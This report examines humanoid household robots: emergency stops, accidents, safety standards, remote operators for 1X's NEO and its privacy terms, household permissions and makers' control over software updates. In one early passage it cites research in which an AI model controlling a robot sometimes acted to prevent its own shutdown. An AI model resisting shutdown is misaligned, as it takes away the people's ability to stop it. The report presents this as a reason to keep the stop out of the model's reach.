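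Quartz overstated what Musk said when it described the chip as a feature he was implementing. He was talking about a robot that Tesla had not yet shown even as a prototype, so the interview is not evidence that the Optimus robots now leaving the Fremont line contain such a chip. Only a specification from Tesla or an inspection of the electronics could settle that.

Read-only memory would protect the stop function from anyone who could replace the rest of the software, including the maker, but it is not enough by itself. The chip would need its own microphone, because altered software could block the sound. It would also need a way to act on the motors. Cutting the power would make the robot fall, and using the ordinary balance software to sit it down would depend on a program that Tesla can change. A small balance routine on the chip would solve this, but Tesla would have to open the robot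 to fix a mistake in it.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that an AI model controlling a robot sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown, and that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it. This is another reason to keep the stop out of the AI model's reach.

### Accidents so far

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of nobody killed or seriously hurt by one of these robots. They have an interest in saying so, but we found no case that contradicts them. The lack of known deaths or serious injuries is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids have worked among the public yet. The known mishaps come mostly from shows and demonstrations, where somebody was filming.

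The clearest failure of an off switch happened in August 2026 at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that a humanoid fell onto its back and flung its arms and legs about after its remote-control link reportedly failed. Engineers tried to hold it and appeared to struggle to power it down. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) traces the scene to a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest, so the thrashing is well documented, but the lost link is an explanation that other outlets repeated. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) notes that available reports indicate a technical fault, not independent action by the robot.

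Once that robot was lying on the floor, cutting its power could no longer make it fall, so an immediate cut would have been the right way to stop it. Either the staff had no quick way to do this, or the switch was on the body they were trying to hold still. A safety computer that could detect when the robot was lying down could choose the category of stop accordingly.

A stop switch would not have helped when a humanoid performing martial arts in China kicked a child. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, described the incident in early June from a recording of the show. Kikar HaShabbat's *חשש גובר מהשלכות כניסת רובוטים* places it in an amusement park in Xinjiang and reports that the child was not seriously hurt and that the organisers stopped the show afterwards. A kick takes a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to press a switch, so protection has to come from keeping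 people at a distance or from sensors that halt the leg when a person comes within reach.

Kikar HaShabbat also describes a robot in a Haidilao restaurant in California that began to move uncontrollably, hit a table and sent dishes and food flying towards the diners. The Wall Street Journal describes the same robot as dancing. A dance routine that is harmless on an empty stage can be dangerous beside a table, even if the robot's motors are working properly.

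Other accidents damaged only the robot. In August 2026 a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and threw off a shower of sparks (Landymore, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, 2026). Sparks point to a hazard that remains after an emergency stop, because the battery stays charged when the motors lose power. On 22 October, Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in Hangzhou, the day after the company unveiled it. Unitree had not commented publicly when Global Times published *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

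Tech Briefs reported that at a trade fair in 2025, Melonee Wise, then at Agility, mentioned a recent video of a humanoid having a "meltdown". Faulty motors or sensors can cause such uncontrolled movements. Wise also said that "zero" humanoids were safe enough to share a space with workers without barriers.

### Safety computers and standards

NVIDIA, whose processors run many robots, launched a system called Halos for Robotics in 2026. Its computer, IGX Thor, contains a safety processor with its own power supply, clock and connections, physically separate from the part that runs the AI. A stop routine on that processor could keep working after the main software crashed. Digit 5 uses the same computer to detect people. The separate processor makes the robot more likely to carry out a stop, but the cameras and AI may still fail to recognise a child.

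Halos also includes a design in which cameras around a site can slow or stop a robot, or temporarily switch off some of its onboard safety functions when the area is clear. NVIDIA's example is a forklift that would otherwise keep stopping inside a trailer. Whoever runs the cameras therefore shares the power to limit and stop the robot.

Halos launched as a set of parts that developers could try in early access. Using it does not certify a robot as safe. A maker can ask NVIDIA's inspection laboratory to check that it has integrated the parts correctly. It must then take the laboratory's certificate to an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland, to get the finished robot certified. Agility is using the laboratory for Digit, and Boston Dynamics is a member.

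An outside body needs a standard to test against, and the main one for bipeds is unfinished. When ISO took up the subject, no international safety standard covered self-balancing industrial robots, according to the original proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body. The standard for factory arms did not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for driverless trucks excluded machines that balance. Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta, a participating supplier. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, which members can still propose changes to. ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028. In January 2026, European standards bodies registered a project to adopt it, according to the German standards institute DIN.

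Even the finished standard won't cover robots in homes, because the draft applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household machines, it refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. That standard, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, so household humanoids are not wholly without a safety standard. ISO later began a revision to widen it to service robots in general. But a walking robot in a family home depends on dynamic stability and has users with no training, and Aaron Prather, who chaired a study group on humanoids at the engineers' association IEEE, argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook both.

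The draft of ISO 25785-1 also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, including by remote control. This gap would matter if the draft's rules were later adopted for household robots.

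## Remote human operators

A remote operator can guide a robot through tasks it can't yet do alone, such as laundry, which engineers call teleoperation. The operator looks through the robot's cameras and usually wears a virtual-reality headset. Because the operator can command the robot and see into the home during a session, the owner's control depends on who can start and end the session and how much of the home it reveals.

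1X sells this help as a feature of NEO and calls it Expert Mode. Bernt Børnich, the company's founder and chief executive, admitted that human operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Later, in mid-2026, 1X advertised a NEO that "works autonomously by default". Dar Sleeper, its vice-president of design and product, said in the Modern CTO podcast episode *When Will Robots Live With Us?* that the main experience was "all AI". When Sleeper spoke, only people at 1X had a NEO at home.

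### A session on NEO

The owner of a NEO robot can book a remote expert for a household job by picking a time in the app and naming the task. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives laundry as an example. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the expert is a 1X employee in the United States, and the owner has to approve the expert's connection at the scheduled time, by voice or on the phone. The rings of light where NEO's ears would be change colour and stay that way while the expert is connected.

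The expert now sees the room through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about an adult's eye level. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the expert can also hear what the robot hears, so someone in California may overhear a conversation at the kitchen table. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich has ruled out jobs involving very heavy, hot or sharp objects.

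1X promises to blur people in the video. SMARTmania points out that this hides faces but not letters on the table, and it doesn't disguise voices either. The software also has to recognise a person before it can blur them, and it may miss somebody half hidden by a door. If the robot blurs the video before sending it, 1X never receives the clear picture, but if a server does the blurring, the clear picture has already left the house.

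Accounts of the forbidden rooms differ. The Robot Report describes them as places where the robot will never go, while according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the robot may not enter them under remote control. The second rule would let NEO scrub the bathroom on its own, but no remote operator could help it if it got stuck there. Under either rule, the robot's camera could still record a bedroom from the corridor if the door was open.

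Sleeper described a looser arrangement than the booked lesson. NEO tries a chore and judges whether it has succeeded. If it hasn't, an operator can step in and finish that one task, but only if the customer has opened a time window for this. He compared it to the help that staff give Waymo's driverless taxis. The owner then consents once to a whole morning, and the robot's failures determine when a person looks in. In Sleeper's example, the customer is at work and so can't see the ear lights.

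SMARTmania explains how the owner gives an expert access to the robot but not how the owner would end a session early. Switching off the router may not be enough, because NEO has 5G as well as Wi-Fi. The owner could resort to force. Sleeper told Modern CTO that somebody half his size could overpower the robot, and that a kick to the knees would immobilise it. But a child or a frail person shouldn't have to rely on force, and an owner who is away from home can't use it.

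The operator's view of the house should end when the session does, but 1X probably keeps some of the data. Each session improves the AI model that NEO runs on, which requires a record of the session, presumably the camera images and the movements the operator made in response.

All these protections rest on the company's word. An owner could test some of them at home, but only in part.

| Protection | What 1X promises | What an owner could check |
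|---|---|---|
| Permission | No expert connects until the owner agrees | Whether a booked session waits for permission, but not whether anyone connects at other times |
| Ear lights | Another colour while an expert is connected | The colour during a booked session, if somebody is at home |
| Blurring | The expert sees people only as a blur | Nothing, because the picture appears in the expert's headset |
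| Forbidden rooms | The robot stays out | Whether it stays out |
| Opting out | 1X does not use the home's data to improve NEO | Nothing, because the data is on 1X's computers |

### Must early buyers share their data?

Ynetnews quotes Børnich as saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product." According to SMARTmania, he describes a kind of social contract in which anyone who buys a NEO in 2026 expects to supply data from their home. But 1X tells customers in its FAQ, as quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), that it neither sells the data nor builds a profile from it, and that anyone who doesn't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out".

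Both statements can be true, since 1X may need data from most of its early customers and still let a few refuse. But it has a strong interest in keeping refusals rare. Sleeper said the company chose homes over factories partly because a robot that sorts parcels all day learns only to sort parcels, whereas varied homes make the model better at everything. Road to VR reports that Børnich also treats privacy as a sliding scale, on which a customer who shares more data gets a robot that works better.

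The opt-out also covers only the use of data to improve the robot. The operator can still see during a session, and a NEO working alone can still send some sensor data to 1X's servers. Opting out after the data has been used for training can't undo much. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer and former official in the New York Attorney General's office, told TechRadar that training a model on somebody's sensitive data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

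The legal documents that 1X published when it opened pre-orders leave most of this out. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, covers names, payments, website visits and job applications. It lists no pictures or sound from a robot and offers no way to opt out of training. 1X promises to delete any data it learns it has collected from a child without authority, unless the law requires it to keep them. That is a normal promise for a website, but a robot in a family home will film children every day. The policy also lets 1X pass personal information to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy, and to authorities that lawfully request it.

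1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), dated a day later, make the privacy policy binding on anyone who pays the deposit. Unless both sides expressly agree otherwise, these two documents are the whole agreement about the pre-order, and the company disclaims any warranty based on product information on its website. At this stage, therefore, 1X has no contractual duty to provide the blurring, the ear lights and the opt-out it advertises, though American consumer law can still treat a false public promise as deception.

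Buyers must also accept 1X's Terms of Sale at the time of purchase. No public copy had surfaced by early December 2026, and the company may have revised the two older documents since 2025, so it is unclear which terms bind someone who takes delivery today. Buyers can check whether the Terms of Sale put the opt-out in writing and whether Expert Mode still works after opting out.

The pre-order terms also limit the NEO to "personal, domestic use" and forbid the customer to resell it. If the Terms of Sale repeat the resale ban, someone who has paid $20,000 for a NEO will own it but not be allowed to sell it.

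### The owner in the headset

1X advertises that customers can pilot their NEO "from anywhere in the world" through the app and a virtual-reality device, which matches reports that owners may drive the robot themselves. The company repeated the offer on its page in June 2026. Sleeper, a 1X employee, said he can steer a NEO with a joystick on his phone or text it an order to open a door. So the function exists inside the company, but his account can't show how well it will work for a customer with an ordinary internet connection.

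If guidance by the owner works well, it could matter more than any promise about blurring, because an owner who can guide the robot through a difficult chore doesn't have to leave the job unfinished or let a stranger take over. But guiding the robot takes up the time it was supposed to save, and folding a shirt with a robot's arms takes practice. This approach will probably suit brief problems best, such as a robot stuck behind a chair.

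Sleeper uses a developer version of the app that lets him reach all the robots on the network at 1X's site in San Carlos. This shows that one person's account can access many robots if the company sets it up that way, though not that staff can access customers' robots at will. An employee's access to a customer's NEO therefore likely depends on a setting in 1X's system, which the customer can't inspect.

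### When nobody mentions the operator

In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO at 1X's headquarters. A person in a headset controlled everything the robot did, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. SMARTmania describes an early press test, without naming the newspaper, in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. The robot also nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

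That test is now more than a year old, and 1X has since changed the robot's hardware and AI. In January 2026 it introduced a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and turns it into movements. In the company's demonstrations, NEO used the model to iron a shirt and scrub a plate. It still had trouble pouring, and the model took twelve seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. Sleeper told Modern CTO that climbing stairs and carrying a laundry basket were solved problems, but that NEO might not yet reliably open an unfamiliar washing machine, and that thin dryer sheets were hard to pinch. This evidence all comes from the company, and it suggests that NEO will still need an operator's help with some laundry tasks.

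1X told the Journal's reporter who was moving the arms. Tesla was less open in October 2024, when its Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a company event. SMARTmania reports that people elsewhere partly controlled the robots and that Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage. Viewers could easily have credited the robots with the operators' skill. Guests might also have spoken less freely if they had known they were talking to a Tesla employee.

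Viewers of promotional videos have the same difficulty. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers on 28 October for any statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos, all from Figure, had such a statement. A fourth labelled parts of the video, and five gave no indication. The site couldn't check the tenth, from 1X. It is little known, and its sample is small. The robot in an unlabelled video may have been acting by itself, but a buyer can't tell.

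In December 2025, a Tesla robot collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected, according to SlashGear. A remotely controlled household robot must therefore be able to put down what it is holding and stand or sit safely on its own when the connection drops.

### How many robots can one operator serve?

If robots need help during a fraction *p* of their working time, one operator can serve at most 1/*p* robots. When *p* is 30%, the limit is 3.3 robots, and three robots would keep one operator busy 90% of the time.

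Even three is optimistic, because requests coincide. If each of three robots needs help 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at the same moment is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

More than a fifth of the time, at least one robot would be waiting for an operator. With two robots per operator, this falls to 9%. A large team does better, since an idle operator can take a call meant for a busy one. Even so, a company with 30 robots at work would need 13 operators, or one for every 2.3 robots, to keep the chance that any robot is waiting below 5%. Real households would be harder to serve than this because their requests aren't independent. For example, many families want the table cleared at seven in the evening.

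A NEO that worked two hours a day and needed help for 30% of that time would use about 18 operator-hours a month. At $25 an hour, the operator would cost $450, nearly all of the $499 monthly subscription. For 10,000 such robots, 1X's first-year capacity, the company would need 6,000 operator-hours every day. The wage and the hours are assumptions, but the estimate shows why 1X wants both the data and customers who book sessions sparingly. If the robots needed help only 5% of the time, one operator could serve up to twenty of them, and the monthly cost per robot would fall to $75.

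Until then, a company can save money by hiring operators where wages are lower. 1X now uses its own employees in the United States, but a buyer should check whether the contract requires it to keep doing so. Hired workers leaked the Roomba pictures even though contracts forbade it.

Tau Robotics hires out a cleaning robot to San Francisco households for $30 an hour, with its own staff supervising. At the same assumed wage of $25 an hour, a technician who watched a single robot would leave Tau $5 an hour to cover everything else, including the $50,000 it costs to make the machine. With three robots per technician, the wage falls to about $8 per robot-hour. The arrangement is clearer to the customer than NEO's, because anyone who hires the robot knows that staff will supervise it and can decline by not booking. The customer owns nothing and can set few of the rules, but the robot and its cameras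 don't stay in the home after the booking. A NEO stays in the house between sessions, so its owner has to trust that nobody connects outside the agreed times.

A commentary in The Robot Report urged 1X to embrace teleoperation and present its NEO robot as a way for people to work remotely in homes, hotels and care facilities. It called on the company to be open about when a person is in control, but also to keep operators anonymous. Anonymity would help protect workers from hostile customers, but customers would not know the name of the person who could see inside their homes.

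### When only the maker's staff can free the machine

The owner of a NEO invites an operator to get a chore done, but the owner of a Tesla Cybercab may need one just to get the car out of the road, because it has no steering wheel. According to MarketBeat's summary of Tesla's annual meeting, Tesla's staff still moved stuck cars remotely in December 2026 because the software that would let owners do it was unfinished.

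Owners can come to depend on remote help in this way. If the staff are busy, the network is down or the company closes the service, owning the car won't get it moving. NEO's buyers would be better off if the advertised piloting function works and doesn't rely on 1X's servers.

### A safer robot and a stranger in the house

Operators can make an early robot safer. A person in a headset may notice things a model would miss, such as that the white speck on a saucer is a pill, or that the toddler has stopped playing and is walking towards the robot. People also understand incomplete instructions. In the Butter-Bench trials, people driving the robot did far better than any of the AI models. An operator can stop a task that is going wrong and ask what the owner meant.

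This applies more to judgement than to balance. NEO nearly fell at the dishwasher while a person was controlling it. The operator sees only what the cameras show and acts over a delayed connection, so if the robot trips, its own software has to keep it from falling.

Defenders of teleoperation say that people already give up some privacy when they let in a cleaner or a plumber, BGR notes. The comparison is fair up to a point. A remote operator doesn't need a house key, can't physically pocket valuables, and works at times the owner has chosen. But a cleaner doesn't normally record the visit to train an AI, and a householder can see where she is looking. A robot's recordings can also reach people outside the session, including hackers and, with a warrant, the police. Børnich has acknowledged that a security breach is always a risk, according to The Jerusalem Post.

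TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 47% were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 39% called it a total breach of privacy, and under 6% were happy to let 1X train NEO in their home. The respondents were volunteers choosing from loaded options about a machine none of them had used, so the percentages are weak evidence of public opinion.

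For now, a supervised robot is better for difficult chores than one that attempts them alone and can't tell a pill from a crumb. It is harder to decide when to schedule the session. If the robot works while everyone is out, it can't fall on anybody, but no one is there to see the ear lights change or notice the operator opening a drawer. If the family stays home, they can watch the robot, but they are within reach of its arms and in view of its cameras.

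## Whom the robot obeys inside a household

The person standing next to a robot is often not the one who bought it. 1X's pre-order terms define the customer as the individual who places the order, but other people will also give the robot instructions or appear in its camera images. The buyer's partner may want the kitchen cleaned while the robot is busy with the buyer's laundry. A six-year-old may send it to fetch biscuits. A paid carer may need it to bring towels while she washes an elderly patient, who may not want a robot in the bathroom. A guest may not realise that it has cameras, and a tenant may rent a flat that comes with the landlord's robot.

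Smart speakers, cameras and thermostats already have this problem. Jang, Chhabra and Prasad noted in *Enabling Multi-User Controls in Smart Home Devices* (2017) that one family member often buys a device and links it to their own account, though the whole home shares it. In its terms for Portal, a camera device for video calls, Meta calls anyone who logs in and creates a profile an "Owner" and makes that person responsible for what other users do and for their consent.

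### Telling people apart

A robot can treat people differently only if it can work out who is giving the order. There are four usual ways to do this.

| Method | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Orders come through an app in which the user has logged in | Anyone holding the unlocked phone passes as the account holder, and a resident without the app has no identity |
| Voice | Software compares the speaker with recordings made earlier | A cold, a loud television or a similar-sounding sister can mislead it, and so can a recording or an AI copy of the voice |
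| Face | Software compares the camera image with stored pictures | The speaker may be behind the robot, in the dark or in another room |
| Phone nearby | The robot or a beacon in the room detects the user's phone by radio | It identifies the phone, not the person holding it, and young children don't have one |

Voice and face recognition cannot identify a person with certainty. The software turns a recording or picture into a list of numbers and accepts the person if the list is close enough to a stored one. The maker decides how close it must be. If the robot wrongly rejected its user 3% of the time, it would ignore about one order a day from somebody who gave it 40. The maker could accept looser matches, but the robot might then accept a visiting grandson as his grandfather.

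How strictly a robot should check who is speaking depends on the order. If someone says "stop", rejecting the right person is far more dangerous than accepting the wrong one, so the robot should obey without checking identity. If someone says "open the front door", accepting the wrong person is far more dangerous, so the robot should check.

### Permissions that people don't use

Once the robot has identified a person, it needs a list of what that person may do. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, built a system of such permissions for lights, locks and other devices. Their app gave each resident a role as administrator, child or guest, and only administrators could change the rules. A rule could limit a person to devices in the same room, or let a child use a device only when an authorised adult was nearby. Someone who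 lacked permission could ask for it, and an administrator would get a message to approve or refuse the request.

A robot could use the same rules. A child might be allowed to ask it for toys at any time, but for scissors only with a parent in the room. A carer might be allowed to command the robot only while she is in the house, and never to see its recordings.

Seven households near Seattle, with 19 active participants, tried the app for about a month. Most experimented with the restrictions for a few days and then settled on the loosest setting. Only one household, a group of roommates, kept any restrictions. They restricted the lights in their own bedrooms, and none of them tried to switch on another's light. The main reason participants gave for not keeping restrictions was that they trusted each other. They also found the restrictions inconvenient, for instance when someone away from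 home wanted to turn off a forgotten light.

Some of the people the rules were meant for were never added to the app. One woman wanted her nanny to control devices only while the nanny was at the house, but found it too much trouble to add her. Another participant let her mother-in-law use an Amazon Echo speaker instead of the app. The speaker did not check who was talking, so commands given through it bypassed every rule.

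These results probably understate how much people would want to restrict a robot, because the participants had volunteered, got on well, and mostly thought that lights were harmless. Some wanted to keep guests and children away from the cameras, and a humanoid has both cameras and hands. A robot's rules would also be harder to set up. A full list for six people, the five powers of control and eight rooms would have 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 settings. Few families would fill that in, so most settings would stay at the maker's defaults.

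### Who ends up in charge

In most homes one person installs the devices, and that person tends to gain power over the others. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019), as summarized by Zeng and Roesner, found that more technically skilled residents could use more functions, knew more about what others in the home were doing, and could restrict what others used. *We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) used a survey and interviews to study the same division. It calls the people who configure a home "pilots" and those who live with the result "passengers".

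This can happen without ill will. In the Seattle study, a woman gave her husband the "child" role because he had caused confusion by pairing some devices several times. He could still use the devices but could no longer change the rules, including the one that assigned him that role.

Tenants and housemates may have less reason to trust whoever is in charge. Zeng and Roesner cite earlier research in which residents did not know that cameras were automatically notifying their landlord. Pattnaik, Li and Nurse point out in *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) that most studies have looked at families, and few at homes shared by unrelated people.

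Domestic abusers have used connected devices to control others in their homes (Apthorpe et al., 2022). Zeng and Roesner describe earlier research in which abusers harassed their victims by operating devices remotely while making it look as though the devices were acting automatically.

A robot would make this tactic easier. If it stopped outside a bedroom door, the person inside could not tell whether it was following its schedule, its AI model had made a mistake, or a partner was driving it with a headset. The account holder could also have it follow someone from room to room, which a fixed camera can't do.

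No case of a household humanoid used in this way has become public, but hardly any are in homes yet. Evidence on other devices shows that abuse happens but not how often, and Zeng and Roesner deliberately left abusive households out of their trial. They warn that the administrator role that lets parents protect a child would also let an abuser shut out a victim. More detailed permissions would not help if the abuser set them.

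### A son, his mother and the bedroom

Suppose a son buys a robot for his 84-year-old mother, who lives alone and fell last winter. The account is in his name. He lives two hours away and has told the robot to keep her in view and call him if she falls. The robot can't obey both of them if his mother, whose mind is clear, tells it to leave the room while she gets dressed.

One position is that the account holder's order should prevail. The son paid for the robot and would have to deal with the consequences of a fall, and putting one person in charge would prevent contradictory orders. Many carers would sympathise. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), a study of an AI agent for older adults with and without cognitive impairment, caregivers wanted to control the agent because they felt ultimately responsible for the older person.

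Under this rule, however, the robot would stay and film the mother getting dressed. The son might learn of a fall sooner, but she would have less say over her own bedroom than she has with a human visitor. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, includes a warning against relatives who force a robot on someone able to decide for herself. It also quotes the researchers Sharkey and Sharkey, who feared that robots which restrain people for their own safety could lead to "authoritarian robotics". Owning the account is also a weak claim to authority over a person, since the son would own it even if his mother had paid for the robot and he had only set up the app.

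Others would let the person physically affected make the final decision, a view with good support among people who would live or work with such robots. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents, relatives and carers all put a resident's autonomy above care. One relative said of a robot that encourages residents to attend therapy, "It should motivate but not decide." Participants in *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025) also insisted that the user keep ultimate control, even if a therapist could influence the robot too.

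Under this rule, the robot leaves on the morning in question, which is the right result. The rule is less convincing if the mother has dementia and sends the robot away at night as she heads for the stairs. A carer in the elder-care study made a similar exception for residents who might get lost on the way back to their rooms, saying that safety came first. But neither the robot nor the son should judge whether the mother can still decide for herself. If a court had made the son her guardian, that appointment, not his purchase of the robot, would give him some authority over her care. The rule also doesn't settle what the robot should do when an order affects two people, such as the mother and a carer who is washing her.

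A third proposal is to let anyone stop the robot but allow only some people to command it. The robot would not need to identify or judge the person stopping it. This is similar to Zeng and Roesner's suggestion that anyone near a device should have basic control of it, as with a light switch.

Applied literally, though, the rule doesn't protect the mother's privacy. "Leave the room" is a command, so if she isn't on the son's list, she can only make the robot stand still in her bedroom with its cameras on. The rule works better if anyone present may make the robot do less, which would include backing away, leaving and turning off its cameras. The mother could then dress in private, and the son could still decide which chores the robot did and when.

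A burglar or a bored child could send the robot away too. That risk is acceptable, since a robot that refused to back off from people it didn't recognise would be more dangerous than one that was easy to dismiss. The more serious problem is that nobody would see if the mother fell. The robot could therefore wait outside the door, knock after twenty minutes and call the son if she didn't answer. He would get a message that it had stopped watching, but no pictures.

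The mother should agree to this arrangement before the robot starts work. One participant in the study of AI agents imagined a family settling its differences and then giving the agent "a more coherent and unified set of instructions". The mother must also be able to use the power she has. According to the review of elderly care, older people with dementia did not know how to turn the robot seal PARO on or off. Its switch is hidden between its tail fins.

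### Whether the AI model would follow the rule

Even if the family agreed on a rule, the robot's AI model might misapply it. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated household robot over 750 short episodes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, at 83.5%, but passed only 77% of the episodes designed around several people with different knowledge and aims. The other recent models from the leading American companies passed 62% to 71% of those episodes. The simulator identified each speaker for the models, so the scores don't include errors in recognising people.

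The models did well when the person who had requested a task changed or cancelled it, with an average pass rate of about 88%. But the mother is asking the robot to abandon a task her son requested. Kim and colleagues classed conflicting requests as negotiation, one of the three skills with the lowest average pass rates (63% to 68%).

*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) showed ten models more than 8,000 generated pictures of household situations and asked them to choose the robot's next action. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy, so a robot left to its own judgement might well stay in a bedroom when someone wants privacy. When the researchers told the models to prioritise a value that conflicted with these preferences, they chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average.

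Kim and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they reversed household rules, for example by telling the robot to serve children before elders. Models that had followed the original rule also followed the reversed one in 56 of 57 cases. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the wording of the instructions may also explain part of the difference in results. "Put privacy first" requires the model to infer which action protects privacy, whereas "serve the children first" names the action. A family would therefore do better to write "leave the bedroom when anyone in it asks" than "respect my mother's privacy". A maker could also put the bedroom rule in ordinary code outside the model.

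*COMMET* (2025) treats a second person's attempt to command a busy home robot as one of several kinds of conflict, and uses a language model to predict the user's preferred solution from five earlier cases. This could spare a family from writing rules, but if all five cases came from one family member, the robot would learn to favor that person's preferences.

### What home robots offer now

1X has published more than most makers about using its robot at home, but little about households with several people. The company advertises a voice interface that gives access to all of NEO's features without a phone. According to 1X's *NEO Home Robot Order Today*, NEO also recognises when somebody is addressing it, which is different from recognising who that person is. The closest 1X has come to describing user identification is Dar Sleeper's remark, reported in eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US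 Homes in 2026*, that a new NEO will introduce itself and ask your name.

| Situation | What 1X has said | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A guest gives an order | NEO takes spoken orders | Whether it treats every voice alike |
| A partner wants their own account | The app manages the robot's chores | Whether a household can have several accounts with different rights |
| A child says yes to a remote expert | The owner can admit the expert by voice | Whether NEO checks that the voice is the owner's |
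| The buyer watches or drives NEO from elsewhere | The app allows both | Whether people in the room can tell, or can refuse |
| Two residents give conflicting orders | Nothing known | Whose order prevails |

It is also unknown how Tesla's and Figure's robots would handle any of these situations.

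## What the maker can still change after the sale

A robot's maker can usually change the software that applies the rules a household agrees on. The buyer owns the hardware but normally gets only a licence to use the software on the maker's conditions, and this licence gives the maker the right to keep changing or limiting the robot after the sale. Some robots also need an account with the maker, and some accept only software that carries the maker's digital signature, so owners can't install their own. These requirements give the maker the means to make such changes.

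### Owning the robot, licensing the software

Under the December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), a customer who buys Spot, a four-legged robot, owns the hardware on delivery, but the company still owns the software. The customer may use the software only with the robot, for the period stated in the order, and may not sell it or pass it on. Customers can resell the robot itself. For example, a university that bought its Spot at a discount may sell it to a non-academic institution after two years. The second owner would presumably need a new licence from Boston Dynamics before the robot could do anything.

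A maker can also stop a robot by letting its licence expire. When Spot went on sale in June 2020, Michael Perry of Boston Dynamics said the company could cancel the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the licence if a buyer broke the conditions, according to an Associated Press story that NDTV carried. Not renewing the licence would eventually deactivate the robot, he said. This could work even on a robot that never goes online, because the licence runs out without a remote command. According to release notes in Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1*, Spot can collect licence updates automatically from a company server, and owners who keep it off the internet can load them by hand.

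Software licences from ANYbotics, a Swiss company that makes a four-legged inspection robot, expire twelve months after delivery unless the contract sets another period, according to its *General Terms and Conditions of Sale*. The operating system is exempt, so the robot should still start in its second year, but it could lack the inspection software the customer bought it for.

Accounts can have a similar effect. Unitree (2023) warns users of Unitree Go, the app for its robot dogs, that they won't be able to use its products and services if they cancel their Unitree account. Unitree may also refuse to cancel the account while the customer still owes instalments. The policy doesn't cover the G1 humanoid, which may have different rules.

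Realbotix requires buyers of its humanoids to subscribe to an app. At the lowest rate, the subscription adds up to about $2,400 over ten years, or 4% of the price of the full-body model. For someone who can afford the robot, that cost is minor compared with the risk that an expired bank card will leave them unable to operate it.

### How an update reaches the robot

Suppose a maker learns that its household robot breaks wine glasses by gripping them too hard. Owners have no say while engineers retrain the model that controls the grip, test it in simulation and on real robots, and package it in a file.

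The maker then signs the file. Its computer reduces the file to a short string called a hash, which comes out differently if anyone alters even one character. It combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the maker holds, to produce a signature. Each robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them:

*Verify*(public key, hash of the file, signature) = valid or invalid

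If somebody changes the file on its way to the robot, the robot calculates a different hash and the check fails. This blocks an intruder's software, but it also blocks software that owners write for their own robots, because the check can't distinguish between the two.

Next, the maker puts the update file on a server and the robot downloads it. This may be the owner's first chance to refuse the update, by keeping the robot offline or, if the maker provides the setting, turning off automatic updates. Unitree says in its app listing that the robot dog connects to the company's cloud for an upgrade once the user has authorised it.

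The robot then checks the update's signature, installs it and restarts. Some devices ask before installing, which gives the owner a second chance to refuse. An installed update is harder to undo, because many makers block a return to older versions that contain known security holes.

According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024), the company controls the keys, and its Spot robot verifies an update's signature before installing it. The system also authenticates installed programs and stops them from running if somebody has tampered with them. The company says these checks are meant to ensure that all software on the robot comes from Boston Dynamics. It allows one exception on the Site Hub, a server at the customer's premises, where the customer's administrators can install their own extensions.

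An owner who refuses an update can lose more than the new feature. Under Positec's *Terms of Use* for the Landroid, a robot lawnmower, owners who decline updates may lose some of the mower's functions or be unable to keep using it. The Landroid is much simpler than a humanoid, but it is already a household robot whose owner can't always keep the version they bought. In the wine glass case, an owner who refused the update would also keep losing glasses.

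1X promises that its humanoid NEO will gain abilities with every update (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). As of early December 2026, no published 1X term had been found on whether an owner can postpone or refuse an update.

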